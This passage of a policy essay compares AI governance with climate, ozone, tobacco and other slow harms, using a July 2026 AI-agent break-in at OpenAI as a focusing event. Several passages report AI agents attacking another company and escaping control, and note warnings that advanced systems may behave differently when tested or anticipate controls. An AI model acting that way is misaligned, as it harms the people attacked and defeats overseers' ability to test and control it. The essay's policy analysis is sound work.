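The July break-in got politicians' attention and fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event reasonably well, although OpenAI's many undisclosed incidents raise doubts about how rare it was.

- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed the attack.
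- **23 July:** members of both parties unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. It would make leading developers build a way to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use, according to Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*.
- **24 August:** a Democratic congressman was trying to add rules on containing models to another bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).
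- **Mid-September:** members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, though many dealt with other subjects.
- **November:** California officials recommended strengthening the state's AI safety laws, and Bonta sued OpenAI.

Congress had not passed any of the safety bills by mid-November. The Democrats, who want to regulate AI, won control of Congress that month, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any law would have to survive a presidential veto. Illinois's governor signed the audit law in July, but the break-in can hardly explain it, because a bill takes months to pass.

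It is also unclear how much of the activity the break-in caused. A bipartisan group of three senators was negotiating an AI safety bill in September. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people close to the talks said the main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher.

Four and a half months after the break-in, it is too soon to conclude that it failed as a focusing event. Congress took almost 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill. At that pace, it would pass a federal AI law in December 2027.

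California's SB 53, which was already in force and should have been the obvious law to use, was little help. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a Mission Local headline that reads "California's first AI-safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks". This is probably because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Bonta turned instead to much older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

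This fits an argument that Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) made in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the think tank Chatham House four months before the break-in. They think that competition between the US and China makes binding global rules on AI nearly impossible for now, and that a crisis could change this. But a crisis mostly speeds up the use of institutions that already exist. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, including red lines, and to give national AI safety institutes formal powers to act in an emergency.

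They studied the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, and concluded that four conditions make lasting reform more likely. The break-in met few of these conditions.

| Condition | Financial crisis, 2008 | COVID-19 | Break-in, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree what the problem is | Yes | No | Partly, since OpenAI and California disagree about fault |
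| It hurts all the major powers alike | Yes | No, countries blamed each other | No, one American company's agents attacked another company |
| Experts have accepted authority | Yes | No | Largely, in cybersecurity |
| Institutions are ready to act | Yes | No, the World Health Organization was too weak | State courts, but no international body |

WannaCry is the closest precedent for the July break-in. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reformed how it handles cyber emergencies, but hardly any international rules followed because no international body was responsible. The July break-in did much less damage, so it is unlikely to lead to a treaty.

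Three crises chosen for their differences can't show which conditions are essential, and Chatham House concedes that the success of the 2008 response is disputed. But the ozone treaty supports the general argument, because governments already had the Vienna Convention when they learned of the Antarctic ozone hole.

A crisis may also draw attention to the wrong part of a problem. The bills introduced after the break-in are mainly about containing models and shutting them down. They would do little about lost jobs, distrust or people's declining influence over institutions, just as stopping a hospital outbreak doesn't reduce antibiotic use.

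Preparing in advance also gives influence to whoever writes the drafts, and AI companies have started writing them. In October 2026, a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

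## Where the comparison with AI fails

Chatham House's advice to draft treaties before a crisis assumes that governments will have time to prepare. The institutions that now control older harms took 20 to 40 years to develop. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) warned that although climate change took decades to confront, "for AI, decades could be too long".

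### Speed

Even the Montreal Protocol took a long time by the standards of AI progress. Governments signed it 28 months after news of the ozone hole broke. From 2019 to 2025, the length of software task that the best AI models could complete doubled about every seven months. At that pace, if the best model could do one-hour tasks at the start of a 28-month period, the best model at the end could do roughly 16-hour tasks. Signing a loose convention first and tightening it later could therefore leave AI almost unregulated in the years that matter most.

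Bengio and colleagues propose that legislators decide in advance which requirements take effect automatically when AI reaches a stated level of ability. The requirements would relax if progress slowed. But it is hard to know when AI has reached that level. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, so a rule could take effect too late.

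In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), Arden Rowell and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor who helped negotiate the 1992 climate convention, recommend that governments regularly review and update rules on new technologies as evidence comes in. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) explains that this is difficult because institutions tend to keep rules that were hard to agree on, even when new evidence gives them reason to change them.

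Rules for the older harms varied in how easily they could be changed. The American sulphur market collapsed partly because Congress had not let the EPA lower the cap. Members of the Montreal Protocol have adjusted it seven times because the treaty gave them that power from the start. *Radical Optionality* similarly recommends legal definitions for AI that regulators can update quickly.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes that fast technological change needs equally fast lawmaking. California's suit against OpenAI gives this view some support because the suit relies on laws much older than AI, but the attorney general could use those laws only after the break-in.

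AI also has fewer institutions to build on. The Ethics Centre contrasts forty years of climate institutions with a handful of underfunded AI safety institutes. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons* (2025) acknowledges that the climate institutions have kept the world's attention on the problem but have not yet shown they can meaningfully cut emissions.

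### Discounting

Low weight on the distant future does little to explain delay if the worst harms are only a few years away.

| Discount rate | Value kept after 5 years | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (Stern) | 93% | 76% | 25% |
| 4.3% (Nordhaus) | 81% | 43% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 78% | 38% | 0.8% |

Stern's discount rate gives a loss a century away about 17 times as much weight as Nordhaus's does, but a loss five years away only 15% more.

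Raimi, an energy researcher, makes the same point about timing in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future. The greatest climate risks lie decades or centuries ahead, whereas some AI experts fear catastrophe within several years. Raimi still applies one idea from climate economics to AI, Weitzman's argument that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify strong policy.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones makes a rough calculation by multiplying three numbers.

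1. Spending 1% more on safety reduces the risk of extinction by at least 0.01% of its current level, which gives a factor of 0.01.
2. The risk is 1% over the next two decades, another factor of 0.01.
3. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

The product is 0.018, which implies spending about 1.8% of national income on reducing the risk. In his full model, Jones puts the risk at 1% over ten years. He assumes that safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. With a discount rate of about 1%, the best level of spending is then 15.8% of income for ten years. Raising the discount rate to 5% and keeping his other numbers lowers this only to about 12%.

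None of this depends on caring about future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes. The weak part of Jones's estimate is his guess at how much spending would help. He finds that spending isn't worthwhile if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

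The discounting debate is still relevant to AI harms that build up over decades. Politicians may also discount more steeply than economists, since a minister who expects to leave office in two years gains little from preventing a disaster five years away.

### Measurement

Governments can argue about shares of a carbon budget because they can measure carbon in tonnes. AI has no equivalent unit, and it isn't clear what would be accumulating.

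| Possible stock | Does it decay? | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The abilities of the best models | Hardly, because developers keep what they learn | Limits on training |
| Copies of publicly released models | No, but they may do less harm as defences improve | Limits on release |
| Decisions that people have handed to AI | Yes, while people still have the skills to take them back | Limits on use |

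*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* treats AI's growing abilities as the equivalent of greenhouse gases because most of the risks depend on them. But the essay also points out that warming can be measured objectively, while AI's abilities, and especially its risks, cannot. A more capable model could also help defenders as much as attackers, so even a perfect measure of ability would not measure harm.

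Kasirzadeh argues that experts on social harms such as bias and experts on catastrophe work with separate categories of risk, so harm can accumulate unnoticed in the gaps between them. Thinking about accumulation could bring the two together, she suggests, but it would not give them a common unit for measuring harm.

Antibiotic resistance shows that policy can work without a single measure of the harm, since researchers have to track many combinations of bacterium and drug. Denmark still cut antibiotic use on farms by counting the tonnes of drugs farmers used. Computing power could serve as a similar measure for AI, though a less reliable one.

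A numerical threshold can also mislead. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, recalls that many campaigners came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge. When 2024 became the first full year above it, they had to explain that the fight wasn't lost. The essay describes a similar problem in arguments about exactly when AI will match human intelligence, because there may be no single point at which AI becomes dangerous.

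### Evidence

Doll and Hill could question 709 people with lung cancer. Nobody can question the victims of an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These figures are evidence of expert opinion, not observed deaths.

The main lesson from tobacco, that companies hid or disputed harm that was already visible, applies less well to AI risks that are still forecasts. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) compares people who dismiss AI risk with people who deny climate change. The comparison is unfair to many of them, because doubting a forecast about a future technology is different from rejecting a century of temperature readings. The paper's stronger point is that climate change adds a few degrees over a century, while AI could improve suddenly and leave much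 less time to learn from early damage.

Ozone is a better precedent for AI than tobacco, because the United States banned most CFC sprays based on a prediction. But chemists could test the reactions behind that prediction in a laboratory, and no theory of how AI would cause a catastrophe is as secure.

Bengio and colleagues propose reversing Kehoe's rule to deal with weak evidence. As in aviation, developers of the most advanced models would have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument with claims that others can test. This could appeal to people who disagree about how powerful AI will become, because it is easier to show that a weak system is safe. The company would be responsible for resolving the uncertainty, which the requirement alone wouldn't remove.

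### Liability

Compensation has more serious limits for AI than for tobacco. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit, and a company could go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage from a smaller one.

If a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. Even if courts worked perfectly, liability would make the company account for only a twentieth of the expected harm. A gradual loss of public trust would be even harder to address through lawsuits, because thousands of AI products might contribute to it.

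*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes nuclear liability rules that often make the plant's operator responsible for accidents and require insurance or a government guarantee. Under similar rules, an AI developer's insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards before an accident. But nuclear laws often cap what the operator owes, so taxpayers or victims may bear the remaining cost.

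Courts could also punish companies for false safety claims, which are easier to prove than the cause of a disaster. Bengio and colleagues recommend this, and it resembles the deception cases that succeeded against tobacco companies.

### Benefits and rivalry

A government that discourages smoking gives up little besides tax revenue. Limiting AI could mean giving up medical research, economic growth and military strength. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that restraint is harder to defend for AI than for climate because nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. This understates how much fossil fuels raised living standards, and antibiotics are even harder to give up. Among the older harms, only tobacco can be given up with little loss, so policies meant simply to shrink an industry are the least likely to suit AI.

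*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presents an economic model in which the best policy is to adopt a technology gradually while society learns about its risks. Gradual adoption keeps many of the benefits, but it is hard to sustain if a rival adopts the technology faster.

There may be no cheap substitute for unsafe AI. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that many clean technologies can now compete with polluting ones on cost, but that safe AI will probably never have an economic advantage over unsafe AI. Unleaded petrol cost more to refine than leaded petrol, but savings on car maintenance more than covered the difference. Safer AI could likewise pay for itself if it prevented enough costly failures.

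Military rivalry is a larger problem for the comparison. No government worried that giving up CFCs would make it lose a war. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which investing in safety can increase overall risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous in that model.

Trade restrictions like the Montreal Protocol's could also backfire if applied to AI. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to one study in Hatz's review, it saw an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see a US-designed treaty that denied chips to non-members the same way.

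Rivals sometimes change course, as China did on climate, but China had solar panels to sell, and restraint in AI offers no comparable export. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that China refused binding climate targets for years and now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels.

### AI's influence on its regulators

Tobacco companies paid scientists and lobbied politicians, but unlike AI, tobacco itself could not advise policymakers. AI may change how voters, officials and experts form their views, including their views about AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that algorithms that promote misleading material make it harder for the public to agree on dangers such as climate change. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push companies, governments and armed forces to rely on AI and cut back on human checking, which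 is a central step in the theory of gradual disempowerment.

This weakens nearly every lesson from the older cases, because their remedies relied on courts, scientists and legislators who could judge the product from outside. Even the lead industry, which paid for almost all the research on lead, could not control an outsider like Patterson. The best response is to keep some researchers and officials independent of AI companies while that is still easy.

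AI could also strengthen regulators. Minnesota's lawyers had to search 33 million pages of tobacco documents, and AI could now make that kind of search much faster. In a lawsuit against an AI company, though, the lawyers would need to be sure they weren't using that company's own model for the search.

### A hazard that adapts

Wiener and Rowell call a risk "reactive" when a technology or its operators may respond to regulation, for example by getting around it, much as European carmakers did with official emissions tests. With AI, the product might react as well as the company. Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced systems may behave differently when someone is testing them. Antibiotic resistance is a partial precedent, because bacteria change in response to the drugs people use to control them.

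The comparison with antibiotic resistance is limited because bacteria don't plan. Resistance arises by chance and spreads through selection, whereas a capable AI system might anticipate a control before encountering it. Denmark's experience is still useful, because vancomycin resistance in its pigs persisted until farmers gave up a second drug as well. Fixing one AI safety test could similarly fail to remove a behaviour if training continued to reward it elsewhere.

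Wiener and Rowell conclude that regulators should combine prevention with ways of coping with the danger. British hospitals did much the same with MRSA when they isolated patients who carried it. Climate campaigners were slow to accept coping measures. In 1992 Al Gore, then a US senator, wrote that belief in adaptation was "ultimately a kind of laziness". *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes this remark as a warning to people working on AI.

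### Why AI might be easier to control

Billions of people cause carbon emissions, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, much as only a few companies produced CFCs. The supply chain for advanced chips is also concentrated. Hatz reviews proposals to control these chips as governments control nuclear material, since officials can count physical objects more easily than they can inspect software. One study argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could be manageable if governments focused on hardware and developed the methods for checking in advance.

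Control over chips has limits, however. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that models also spread cheaply once a developer releases their weights. Anyone can then copy the model file, whereas a factory had to make every tonne of CFCs. The advantage of having few developers may therefore be temporary. Having few producers also doesn't guarantee control, as the lead additive showed.

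AI company leaders are more open about the danger than tobacco or oil executives were. In October 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the world must take AI's risks as seriously as the climate crisis, according to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. Raimi notes that AI companies have for years asked the US government to intervene, and that without federal rules none of them has an incentive to slow down.

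In 1986, DuPont wanted a treaty that would also bind its European rivals. An AI company can likewise want regulation for both public and commercial reasons. But a company that supports regulation in principle can still oppose a strict bill, and safety advocates objected to a bill that Anthropic drafted.

AI safety may also be cheaper than climate policy, which requires trillions of dollars of new equipment. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* calls the cost of AI safety measures trivial by comparison, but doesn't count the benefits people would lose if regulation slowed AI down. Bengio and colleagues want companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which would be a large sum.

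### Do analogies give usable advice?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives and financial help for poorer countries. It adds that AI may need new institutions because it moves faster, involves more varied actors and affects competition more immediately. One could reasonably object that such lists of success factors describe favourable conditions without saying how to create them. For example, a government can't create a scientific consensus the way it can set up a fund.

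Even good advice may go unused. Raimi draws four lessons from energy policy, including that communities should benefit from the data centres they host and that governments should plan for job losses. But he observes that many sound climate policies, such as carbon prices, are "gathering dust", and asks whether the same will happen to AI policy.

Matthijs Maas catalogued 55 ways of describing AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He worries that each comparison directs attention to certain policies and away from others. People who think of AI as a product turn to consumer-safety law, while people who think of it as a weapon focus on stopping its spread. A poor comparison can be hard to remove once it gets into law.

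Maas cites a 2011 experiment that suggests how strongly metaphors affect people's opinions on policy. People who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. The metaphor influenced their opinions, but most people in both groups still preferred policing.

After reviewing 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, Hatz defends analogies because they can supply useful concepts, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss and show which methods won't work, even when the two technologies differ greatly. The Baruch Plan, for example, is useful to people designing an AI treaty because it failed. But nuclear history is a single case that nobody can rerun under different policies. Six slow harms provide more cases to compare, though people can still pick the one that suits their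 position, such as ozone to support an AI treaty or tobacco to oppose one.
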